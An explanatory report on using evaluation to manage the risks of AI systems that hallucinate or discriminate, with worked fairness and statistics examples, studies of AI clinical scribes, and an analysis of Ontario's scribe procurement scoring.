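# Evaluation as the basis of risk management for AI systems that hallucinate or discriminate

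## How measurement drives the management of AI risk

Hospitals, law firms, employers, banks and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, answer questions and sort people. These systems can state falsehoods and treat some groups of people worse than others. Risk management means keeping the harm from such faults within agreed limits. Much of its evidence comes from evaluation, in which people run the system on known cases, count the faults, and repeat the count when the system or its use changes.

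The provider that develops an AI system and puts it on the market usually shares the job of managing its risks with the deployer that uses it, such as a hospital or a city. Each lacks information that the other has. In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that developers often don't know how customers will use a system and may not disclose how they measured its risks.

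### From an error to a harm

A hallucination is output that is false, or that its source material does not support, but is stated as if it were true. For example, a hospital discharge letter might list a drug the patient never took. Leaving out a drug the patient does take is an omission, which needs to be counted separately because a very short letter can be free of hallucinations and still be dangerous. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume on generative AI, traces hallucinations to the design of the models. A language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training text, and a probable sentence can be false.

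A hallucination rate means little without its unit. Suppose that 100 letters, each 20 sentences long, contain a total of ten hallucinated sentences, all in different letters. The rate is 0.5% of sentences but 10% of letters, so a vendor and a critic could each accurately quote the figure they prefer.

Discrimination can be open, as when an employer rejects people because of their race or sex. Disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent, is harder to spot. Software can have this effect even if its data contain no field for race, because other details, such as dialect, can stand in for it. A system can also work less well for some people. NIST gives the example of language models that perform worse in certain dialects. It adds that if users trust such a system equally for everyone, the group it serves badly may end up worse off than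 with no AI.

These errors are hazards, or possible sources of harm, rather than harms themselves. Harm is injury to health, safety or rights, and risk is the probability that a harm occurs, combined with its severity. A false sentence in a discharge letter injures a patient only if several other events follow. Suppose one letter in 50 gives a wrong dose, the signing doctor overlooks one wrong dose in ten, and one overlooked dose in 20 injures somebody. Then one letter in 10,000 leads to an injury, and a hospital that sends 500,000 letters a year should expect about 50 injuries a year. A second hospital with the same software but more careful readers would have the same hallucination rate and a lower risk.

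Readers may not stay careful, either. NIST describes automation bias, an excessive deference to automated systems, and notes that people may come to rely too much on generative AI as it becomes more reliable. A better model could therefore make fewer errors, but doctors could miss a larger share of them. Testing for this requires studying doctors as they use the tool, which few evaluators do. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. In its example of misinformation, testers can check factual accuracy from the output alone, but they need experiments with users to learn whether people believe a false statement, and a study of the wider system to learn how it spreads.

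Discrimination poses a further difficulty, which NIST mentions in a footnote, because whether something counts as a harm depends on the baseline it is compared with. A diagnostic tool might improve tumour detection for everyone, but much more for men than for women. No group is worse off than it would be without the tool, but women are worse off than they would be if it served both groups equally. NIST avoids the dispute by choosing examples in which the AI system leaves someone worse off than no system would. This is reasonable in a guidance document, but it leaves cases like the diagnostic tool unresolved.

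### The risk management cycle

Makers of medical devices have long worked through such risks in the order set by the international standard ISO 14971. European standards bodies have drafted a risk management standard for AI. The steps are easiest to follow through an example, here a hospital that wants to buy the software for discharge letters.

The staff first list the hazards. Doctors, pharmacists and patients might name wrong doses, invented diagnoses, missing allergies, and worse letters for patients who speak through an interpreter. Exploratory testing adds to the list, especially red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. A test set rarely exposes a hazard that nobody thought to include, so the list should also draw on reports of incidents with similar systems.

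Next they estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Testing helps most with estimating likelihood. If reviewers compare 200 letters with the patients' records and find four wrong doses, they have a frequency. Clinicians judge severity. A wrong dose of a blood thinner is more likely to kill a patient than a wrong dose of a vitamin, and an average over all errors hides that difference.

Before the decisive test, the hospital sets its acceptability criterion, the limit that decides whether it may accept the remaining risk. It does this first because a team that already knows its result is 5% will find reasons why 5% is fine. NIST explicitly does not prescribe a tolerance for risk. It refers organisations to the law and the norms of their sector, and asks them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where neither provides one. Some other industries have limits set by law. *Quantitative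 AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) gives the example of refrigerators, whose yearly electricity consumption US law caps in kilowatt hours. The paper found that AI regulations had not yet specified what values a measure should reach. New York City's law on hiring software, for instance, requires a published bias audit but sets no pass mark.

Evaluation can inform the choice of a limit. The hospital could measure how many hours the software saves and how often doctors make mistakes in letters they write themselves, though NIST cautions that human baselines are hard to construct because people and AI systems perform tasks differently. But testing cannot determine how many injured patients would be acceptable in exchange for the hours saved. That is a value judgement, and the people who make it are seldom the ones who would be injured.

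Piorkowski and colleagues list properties that a risk metric should have, and three matter most. The metric should be reliable, so that the same system gets the same score whoever measures it. It should be valid, meaning that it captures the thing of interest. And a difference between two scores should correspond to a meaningful difference in risk. Metrics most often fail on validity. A program that counts the words a letter shares with a doctor's version is perfectly reliable, but it will rate a letter that says "50 mg" as nearly identical to one that says "5 mg". Generative systems can also produce different outputs from the same input, so each test case needs more than one run.

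The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of metric. Weidinger and colleagues argue that static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, are poorly suited to showing how a system performs in real use, although companies cite them in release decisions and marketing. For the hospital, this means testing the system on its own letters, which reflect its mix of patients and abbreviations.

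If the result misses the criterion, the provider or the hospital applies a risk control, which is a change to the system or its use that should reduce the risk. The provider might make the software link every dose to its place in the record, or the hospital might bar the software from the wards where errors are worst. A breakdown of the errors helps the team choose a control, but the team has to measure again to find out whether it works. The second test should also cover errors that the control was not aimed at, because an instruction to leave out anything doubtful, for example, may well replace some hallucinations with omissions. The test needs fresh cases too, because a team that keeps adjusting a system against the same 200 letters ends up with a system that does well on those letters but not necessarily on others.

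Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied. Someone with the authority to refuse release compares it with the criterion and decides whether to release the system. NIST advises that where severe harms are occurring or significant ones are imminent, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. In other cases, the decision-maker has to weigh benefits, costs and alternatives that no test fully captures.

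The last step, post-market monitoring, starts at release. The provider and the deployer collect and review evidence from actual use. Weidinger and colleagues compare this with monitoring medicines, whose rarer side effects are nearly impossible to foresee in trials. Reports to a US incident database helped researchers discover myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. In the hospital, monitoring could mean checking a monthly sample of letters and giving family doctors an easy way to report mistakes. Each new kind of mistake goes onto the list of hazards, and the cycle begins again.

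### Measuring unequal treatment

To measure discrimination, evaluators have to count results separately for each group. In a hypothetical example, a program selects job applicants for interviews. Two hundred people apply from each of two groups, and a panel of experts has judged, independently of the program, who is qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified | 100 | 100 |
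| Qualified and selected | 80 | 60 |
| Unqualified and selected | 20 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 100 of 200 = 50% | 90 of 200 = 45% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 100 = 20% | 40 of 100 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 100 = 20% | 30 of 100 = 30% |

The selection rate is the share of applicants whom the program selects. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. For group B, it is 45 / 50 = 0.90. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in their 1978 employment guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The program passes this test because group B's ratio is above 0.80.

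The error rates look much worse. The false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the program rejects, is 40% in group B, twice the rate in group A. The false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom the program selects, is also higher in group B, and these extra selections keep the group's selection rate up. The impact ratio does not reveal the problem because it depends on how many people in each group get an interview, regardless of whether they are qualified.

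The opposite can happen too. Suppose that only 50 of the 200 applicants in group B are qualified, and that the program makes errors at the same rates in both groups, 20% of each kind. It now selects 40 qualified and 30 unqualified people from group B, a selection rate of 35%. The impact ratio drops to 0.70 and the program fails the four-fifths rule, although a qualified person has the same chance in either group. This is no accident of the numbers. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates equals

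(difference in the share qualified) × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate),

which here is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. The gap closes only if the groups are equally qualified or if the program does no better than chance. So whenever the groups differ in the share of qualified people, a program of any use cannot have both equal selection rates, which specialists call demographic parity, and equal error rates, which they call equalized odds. NIST names both measures in its generative AI volume and leaves the choice to the user. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 fairness metrics in all.

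Which error rate matters depends on what selection means for the person. In hiring, an error typically harms a qualified applicant whom the program rejects, so false negatives deserve attention. When a city uses software to pick welfare claimants for investigation, selection is a burden, and the false positive rate is the share of honest claimants the software picks. The group selected most often is then the disadvantaged one, so readers have to interpret the impact ratio in reverse.

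Auditors often use the impact ratio partly because they can calculate it from the program's decisions and the applicants' groups. To calculate error rates, they would need to know how each applicant would have done the job, which an employer never learns about the people it rejects. The table fills that gap with an invented panel of experts. Real evaluators have to use a substitute such as past performance ratings, and if managers rated one group unfairly, the error rates will reflect that unfairness.

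### How far to trust a measured rate

Every rate from a test comes from a sample. If the hospital's reviewers read 200 letters and find hallucinations in ten, the measured rate is 5%, but another 200 letters would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. For a rate p among n independent cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.0154. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 2% to 8%. With so few errors, statisticians prefer a more accurate formula, which gives 2.7% to 9%. The interval is called 95% because, if many teams each drew 200 letters and calculated an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

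If the hospital's limit is hallucinations in 7% of letters, a measured rate of 5% is below the limit, but the data are also compatible with a true rate of 8%. If the reviewers had read 2,000 letters and found hallucinations in 100, the interval would run from about 4% to 6%, and the hospital could be fairly confident that the true rate was below the limit. A well-written criterion therefore states whether the measured rate or the upper end of its interval must stay below the limit.

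Sampling error is an even greater problem when the provider re-measures after adding a control. Suppose reviewers read 200 new letters and find hallucinations in four, so the measured rate falls from 5% to 2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from an improvement of 6.6 percentage points to a deterioration of 0.6, so the control may have done nothing. The hiring result is no more certain. With 200 applicants per group, the impact ratio of 0.90 has an interval of roughly 0.73 to 1.11, which extends well below the four-fifths threshold.

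The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for reviewers who overlook errors or a sample that came entirely from one ward.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (January 2023) groups these practices into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, and Map covers a system's context and possible effects. The other two, Measure and Manage, contain most of the cycle. Under Measure, according to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations should test a system before deployment and regularly during operation, under conditions like those of its real use, and report the uncertainty of their results. They should involve assessors who did not build the system, examine fairness and bias, document the risks they cannot measure, and check whether their metrics are effective. Before deployment, they should also demonstrate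 that the residual risk does not exceed their tolerance.

In the Manage function, the organisation uses the measurement results to decide whether development or deployment should go ahead, and whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. It documents the residual risk for buyers and users, keeps a way to switch the system off, monitors it after release, and gives people a way to appeal against its outcomes. NIST says that the items are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order. Since each organisation also sets its own risk tolerance, one with lax limits could work through every item and still release a harmful system. An outsider can use the framework to decide what to ask, but still has to examine the measurement results.

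The Generative AI Profile, a companion volume published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including harmful bias and "confabulation", NIST's term for hallucination. Some commenters had objected that "hallucination" attributes a human trait to a machine. NIST's term is also a little broader, because it includes output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts an earlier statement in the same context. The suggested actions include verifying the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release, and not extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests. The profile also advises organisations to reassess a third-party model when they use it for a purpose the first tests did not cover, and to retrain or retire a model that performs outside the limits they have set themselves.

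NIST is revising the framework but had published no new version by the autumn of 2026, and its generative AI profile still dates from 2024. Its only addition in 2026 was an April concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), which now opens with a note on the update, the White House directed the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework uses the words "diversity, equity, inclusion" in an item about the workforce but not in the item on testing for fairness and bias, so the revision might leave the testing item unchanged.

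On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. Within a day, NIST renamed its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which keeps its original publication date and still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under the old name.

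## Reducing hallucinations in AI-written clinical notes through repeated tests

Many doctors now use AI scribes to draft their notes. The scribe records and transcribes the conversation with the patient, then a language model turns the transcript into a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Several hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) use a scribe made by Tortus AI, a London company. Tortus has tried to reduce hallucinations and omissions in the drafts by changing its system and counting these errors again after each change. It published the counts, including those for changes that made the notes worse.

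### How the company counted errors

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments with the language model GPT-4. In each, the model wrote notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, mostly mock ones from a public collection, for a total of 450 notes. The team aimed to change one thing at a time, usually the prompt, which is the written instructions given to the model with the transcript.

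Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, then marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript as omissions if they were missing from the note. If the doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience decided. Tortus built a platform for this work called CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI, where LLM means large language model). For a sentence in the note or the transcript, it highlights the closest matching passage in the other document.

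The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. The preprint of the paper by Asgari and colleagues gives examples. One note contained an urgent referral to an emergency department that nobody had mentioned. Another stated "No other significant symptoms" about a patient who had reported tiredness and feeling hot. In one major omission, the note left out that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs of cigarettes a day. Some minor hallucinations were probably true. The reviewers described one assessment of a chronic cough as accurate, but counted it as a hallucination because the doctor had never said it.

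The team also scored the risk of major errors on a grid adapted from medical device practice. The grid combines five levels of consequence, from a slight injury to one patient up to the deaths of several, with the likelihood of the error, from "very low" (fewer than 1% of notes) to "very high" (more than 90%). An error that could kill one patient scores 2 out of 5 if its likelihood is very low, and 3 if it is low. According to TORTUS's *CREOLA*, the company assumed the worst case, in which the clinician signs the note without correcting it, so the grid uses the likelihood of an error rather than of an injury.

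Twenty-five notes are too few to measure low error rates, since a single faulty note makes the rate 4%. At 95% confidence, 25 notes without an error would show only that the true rate is below about 11%. Showing that fewer than 1% of notes contain an error would take about 300 error-free notes. The paper also sets no acceptability criterion, and Ontario likewise set no minimum accuracy score when it bought AI scribes.

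### Hallucinations and omissions across the 18 experiments

The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) and rated 84 of them (44%) as major. They also found that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) were wrongly missing from the notes. Of these omissions, 286 (17%) were major.

A single hallucination was more likely to be major than a single omission, so Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are the more dangerous error. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A hospital that tested only for hallucinations would have missed 77% of the major errors.

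Fabrications, which had no basis in the transcript, made up 82 of the 191 hallucinations. In another 56, the note denied something that had come up in the consultation. The authors worry most about these denials, because a later reader without the transcript can't tell which version is true. The remaining hallucinations mixed up unrelated topics (33) or invented a cause (20). For example, one note described a patient's chest pain as "possibly stress related" although the physician had not. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

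The 1.47% is an average over versions the company kept, versions it dropped, and one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves, so it is not the error rate of any product. One failed version produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

### A better prompt and a failed control

The main comparisons start from Experiment 3, in which the company tried a new prompt structure. Experiment 8 used a rewritten prompt. In Experiment 5, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from that list.

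| Errors in 25 notes | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8: rewritten prompt | Experiment 5: facts extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Minor hallucinations | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

The rewritten prompt included instructions to record important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and to always document whether the patient had drug allergies. The model also had to give the dose and frequency of every medicine, and write "unknown" where the transcript did not give the status of a problem. Most of these instructions concern details that a note might leave out, and omissions fell clearly. The new prompt also used a different template and dropped a warning that every decision was a matter of life or death. Because the prompt changed in so many ways at once, we cannot tell which changes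 helped.

Extracting the facts from the conversation before writing the note increased major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and nearly doubled major omissions. The team rejected the change without putting it through the safety assessment. The paper doesn't establish why the change failed. One possibility is that an isolated fact loses the context that shows what it refers to, and the model can't recover that context when it writes the note. A company that relied on its engineers' intuition might well have released this version, because a list of facts seems easier to check and to turn into a note than a conversation.

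Another series of experiments tested notes in a fixed structure that electronic record systems can read. Over four versions of the prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, minor omissions from 130 to 54, and hallucinations from 4 to 3. A later template-based method produced more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than Experiment 8.

### Whether chance could explain the results

Suppose that the rewritten prompt made no difference. Each of the five major hallucinations in Experiments 3 and 8 was then equally likely to turn up in either, and the probability that at most one of them fell in Experiment 8 is that of getting at most one head in five coin tosses:

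(1 + 5) / 2⁵ = 6/32 ≈ 0.19.

So a new prompt that made no difference would do at least this well about one time in five. Researchers conventionally require a probability below 0.05, and even a fall from 4 to 0 would have had a probability of 1/16, or about 0.06. With only four major hallucinations at the start, no result could have met that standard, however good the new prompt was.

The same calculation gives 0.012 for the fall in major omissions from 24 to 10, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement. For the rise in major hallucinations from 4 to 25, it gives about 0.00005, or one in 19,000. The coin-toss model makes both results look somewhat stronger than they are, because errors cluster. A model that misunderstands one consultation may make several errors in the same note. Clustering could weaken the evidence for the improvement in omissions, but it seems unlikely to explain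 the rise in hallucinations.

A small test can thus be enough to reject a bad change but not to confirm a good one. If the proportions had stayed the same with 50 notes per version, the counts would have been 8 and 2 and the probability 0.055. With 100 notes, the counts would have been 16 and 4 and the probability 0.006. The reviewing doctors earned £5 a note, so their fees for 100 notes would have been £1,000 per version, on top of the senior clinicians' time.

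Experiment 8 may also look better than it is. The authors singled it out as one of their two best experiments, and the best of many noisy results is usually partly lucky. They also developed the prompts on the same mock consultations they used to test them.

The company's marketing leaves out all of this caution. TORTUS's *The Shell*, a page about an automatic checking system that the company built later, advertises a "75% major hallucination reduction" and cites the journal. This figure is the fall in major hallucinations from 4 to 1, which came from a change of prompt, while the total number of hallucinations fell from 9 to 8.

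Asgari and colleagues also write that their best versions made fewer errors than people do. Their benchmark comes from an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, who counted one error and four omissions per human-written note. They compare this with only the major errors in Experiment 8, which were 1 hallucination and 10 omissions across 25 notes. With minor errors included, the model made 0.32 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note, which is still below the benchmark, though not by much for omissions. When the company's own clinicians wrote notes from transcripts, they made slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions.

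All the authors worked for Tortus at the time, and two of them reviewed all the doctors' annotations and scored the possible harm. The company had an interest in finding few errors, but to its credit it published the failed experiments, which it could have left out. The use of mock consultations is probably the more serious weakness. GPT-4 received finished transcripts, so the experiments could not reveal errors that begin when software mishears a patient. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the company expects newer ones to make fewer errors.

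### From sentences to notes

Doctors sign whole notes, so the number of hallucinations per note is a better guide to how often they will meet an error than the rate per sentence. Notes in the Tortus experiments averaged 28.9 sentences (12,999 / 450). At a rate of 1.47% of sentences, that makes 0.42 hallucinations per note, or about two hallucinations for every five notes. If the hallucinations were scattered at random, about a third of the notes would contain at least one.

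This conversion helps to make sense of a later study with a seemingly much worse result. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe in their own clinics in July and August 2024. It drafted 7,545 notes. The hospital asked each physician to rate 20 drafts from their own visits in a short online form, and most did fewer, so that it ended up with 356 ratings. A form typically took 38 seconds. It asked about four faults:

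- hallucinations, meaning inaccurate information that nobody had discussed and the AI had made up;
- omissions;
- "accidental inclusions", such as a remark by the physician that the draft attributed to the patient;
- bias, meaning content or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients.

For each fault, the physician rated the possible harm from 0 to 5, on the assumption that nobody corrected it.

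The physicians reported hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5%), omissions in 64 (18%), accidental inclusions in 33 (9.3%) and bias in 4 (1.1%). They found an error with a harm rating of 4 or 5 in 19 drafts (5.3%). One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious (95% interval roughly 260 to 620).

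The UC Davis hallucination rate of 11.5% can't be compared directly with the Tortus rate of 1.47%, because only the UC Davis figure is a share of notes. Around a third of the Tortus notes contained hallucinations, but that average includes the failed experiments, so comparing it with the UC Davis figure is unfair to Tortus. In the last of Tortus's structured versions, the reviewers found 3 hallucinations in 25 notes, so at most 12% of notes were affected, which is very close to the UC Davis result.

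The graders also worked differently. The Tortus reviewers compared every sentence with a transcript and counted any unsupported statement as a hallucination, even if it was medically sound. The UC Davis physicians worked from memory, usually a few hours after the visit, and were asked to report only false information as hallucinations. Their form had a separate count for misattributed remarks, some of which the Tortus reviewers would have called hallucinations. Adding the accidental inclusions would raise the UC Davis share to as much as 21%. These figures don't show which scribe was more accurate.

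*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) uses another unit. Researchers at MedStar Health, a US hospital group, had medical residents and stand-in patients read scripts from 11 real visits aloud to two commercial scribes. They found 127 errors in 44 draft notes, an average of 2.9 per note, and 70% of the drafts had at least one. These figures look high next to 0.42, but they include omissions, which made up 88 of the 127 errors. Another 20 were inappropriate additions or incorrect statements, the nearest equivalent to hallucinations.

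| Study | Headline figure | Hallucinations per note | Omissions per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of sentences | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Taylor | 11.5% of notes | at least 0.12 | at least 0.18 |
| Biro | 2.9 errors of all kinds per note | 0.45 | 2.0 |

The Tortus and MedStar studies found nearly the same rate of hallucinations once their results are converted to the same unit, though the match is partly luck because their definitions differ. The UC Davis numbers are minimums because the physicians recorded only whether a draft had each kind of error, not how many. Their count of omissions is so much lower that imperfect memory probably explains part of the difference. A physician has to recall that the patient mentioned something to notice that it is missing from the note.

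Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) cite published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, their checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries. The lowest rate matches the one that the Tortus reviewers found per sentence. Khoruzhaya and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in task and method, and want researchers to document how they detect hallucinations. They also cite a review in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patients.

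### Eleven scribes against clinicians

A hospital can't tell from an error rate whether the scribe is worse than what it would replace. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans, compared AI scribes with human note-takers in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five simulated primary care visits with trained actors as patients. As The Hospitalist reports, 11 AI scribes and three humans produced notes for each visit. Six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to NEJM Clinician. They gave up to five points for each of ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination, for a maximum of 50.

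The humans scored higher in all five cases. The scores below come from *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a news report on the blog Awesome Capital.

| Case | Humans | AI scribes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain, with both speakers masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, seen by a nurse | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
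| Pharmacy visit, patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient, both speakers with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The differences in the two visits with accents were small enough to be due to chance. More than half of the total gap came from the noisy recording. The Tortus experiments could not have exposed this weakness, because they began with a clean transcript. But noise and accents each appeared with only one or two medical problems, so the researchers could not separate their effects from those of the case. Testing whether scribes serve patients with an accent less well would require recording the same consultation with and without the accent.

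The AI notes scored 0.9 points lower than the human ones on freedom from hallucination. This rating cannot be converted into hallucinations per note, because a rater might take off one point for a single invented diagnosis or for three trivial slips. The largest gaps were in thoroughness (1.2 points) and organisation (1.1), which fits with the high number of omissions in the other studies.

The result probably understates how well the scribes would compare with clinicians in practice, because the humans wrote their notes from recordings, with no other patients waiting. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, compared AI drafts with clinicians' usual notes for the same appointments. The AI drafts scored slightly higher overall, at 37.1 points out of 40 against 34.6. They did better on thoroughness and organisation but a little worse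 on accuracy. This is weak evidence, from only 18 pairs of notes, but it suggests that the conditions in which humans write their notes matter a good deal.

A hospital also can't use the VHA study to choose a product, because the researchers' contracts barred them from interpreting results for individual vendors. The study scored drafts that clinicians had not yet edited. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told the news service behind The Hospitalist's report that no research had yet examined the edited notes that enter the record.

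### Measuring again in real use

Tortus has since tested The Shell, its automatic check for hallucinations, in simulations and in live consultations. The results appear in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection of reports that companies wrote and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published. In simulation, The Shell cut the share of text chunks with hallucinated content from 2.2% to 0.3%, a reduction of 86%. In live use, where hallucinations were more common, the share fell from 2.9% to 1.3%, a smaller reduction of 55%. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* similarly concludes from the programme as a whole that controlled tests alone do not adequately represent real performance, and that developers should design monitoring from the outset.

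Tortus says on its product page that The Shell removes 92.7% of "detected hallucinations" in live use. This figure and the 55% can both be true, because the 92.7% doesn't account for hallucinations the system fails to detect.

UC Davis wants to keep monitoring its AI scribe after the pilot without asking physicians to fill in forms indefinitely. Its plan combines their ratings with a figure that the vendor can calculate automatically, the percentage of words that a physician changes before signing. In the pilot, the median was 9%, and physicians left 15% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 2% to 69%. The hospital intends to track trends in both heavily edited and unedited notes, which could be early signs that the software has changed or that physicians have become less vigilant.

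The editing figure takes little effort to collect, but it is ambiguous. A rise in unedited notes could mean that the drafts have improved or that physicians have stopped reading them, which would be dangerous. The hospital also depends on the vendor for the data, and technical problems limited that data to 960 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot. Taylor's team is now studying how well the vendor's figures track physicians' own ratings. Until the team knows, somebody has to keep rating a sample of drafts. At the pilot's typical pace, rating a hundred would take about an hour.

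Neither measure is well suited to finding discrimination. If a scribe omits more symptoms when patients have a strong accent, each of these patients' notes will only look incomplete, and a physician who rates one note at a time has no reason to report bias. The UC Davis team linked its ratings to patients' characteristics, but it used those characteristics only to describe the sample and did not compare omission rates between groups.

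## Ontario's purchase of AI scribes without a minimum score for accuracy

Ontario tested the AI scribes it was buying for the whole province before they were used with patients. Its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, had clinicians grade notes written by the bidders' software, and the clinicians found wrong drugs and invented findings. The agency then approved 20 vendors, all of which had submitted notes with errors. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a special report that the Auditor General of Ontario published in May, shows how this could happen.

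Approval put the vendors on a list from which doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists can buy a scribe. They can also choose an unlisted product, or none. According to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the arrangement runs from April 27, 2025 to April 27, 2028. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), two family doctors who use scribes write that the list matters even though it is optional, because physicians had an assurance that approved products met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage".

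### Two recordings and 20 vendors

Supply Ontario gave all the vendors the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a clinician and a patient. Each vendor ran them through its software and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

Twelve of the 20 approved scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made up details, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Some notes included "no masses found", or described the patient as anxious, when nobody in the recording had mentioned either. Omissions were the most common fault. Seventeen scribes left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

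These are shares of vendors, not of notes. Because all the vendors worked from the same recordings, one unusual or badly pronounced name could account for many of the 12 errors. Two notes per vendor are also too few to estimate well how often a particular scribe fails. A scribe that made serious mistakes in 20% of its notes would still have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of making none in both recordings, so some of the eight vendors that got the drug right may just have been lucky.

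The vendors produced their notes offline, without an evaluator watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the results, but the Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times. If a scribe makes an error in half of its notes, the chance that five independent attempts at the same recording all contain one is only 1 in 32, so a vendor that picked the best of five would nearly always have a note without errors to submit. The auditors describe this as a risk and don't accuse any vendor of doing it. The errors from all 20 vendors are more worrying, though, because repeated attempts could only have improved their results.

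### Why the errors made no difference

Supply Ontario selected vendors in two stages. In the first, vendors declared that they met a set of requirements, including security controls and the ability to generate comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators awarded up to 530 points, and a vendor needed 371, or 70%.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
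| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Outside audit of security (SOC 2 Type 2) | 20 | 7 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

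A company's presence in Ontario, including its ownership and the location of its headquarters, counted for almost eight times as much as the accuracy of its scribe's notes. Accepting the agency's contract without changes counted for more than two and a half times as much as accuracy.

No criterion in the second stage had its own minimum score. A vendor needed 371 points to pass and could get 510 with a zero for accuracy. If it also got zero for bias controls and everything related to security, it could still get 407. The average approved vendor would have passed with 393 points even if its notes had earned none. The accuracy score could determine whether a bidder passed only if the bidder's other points totalled between 351 and 370.

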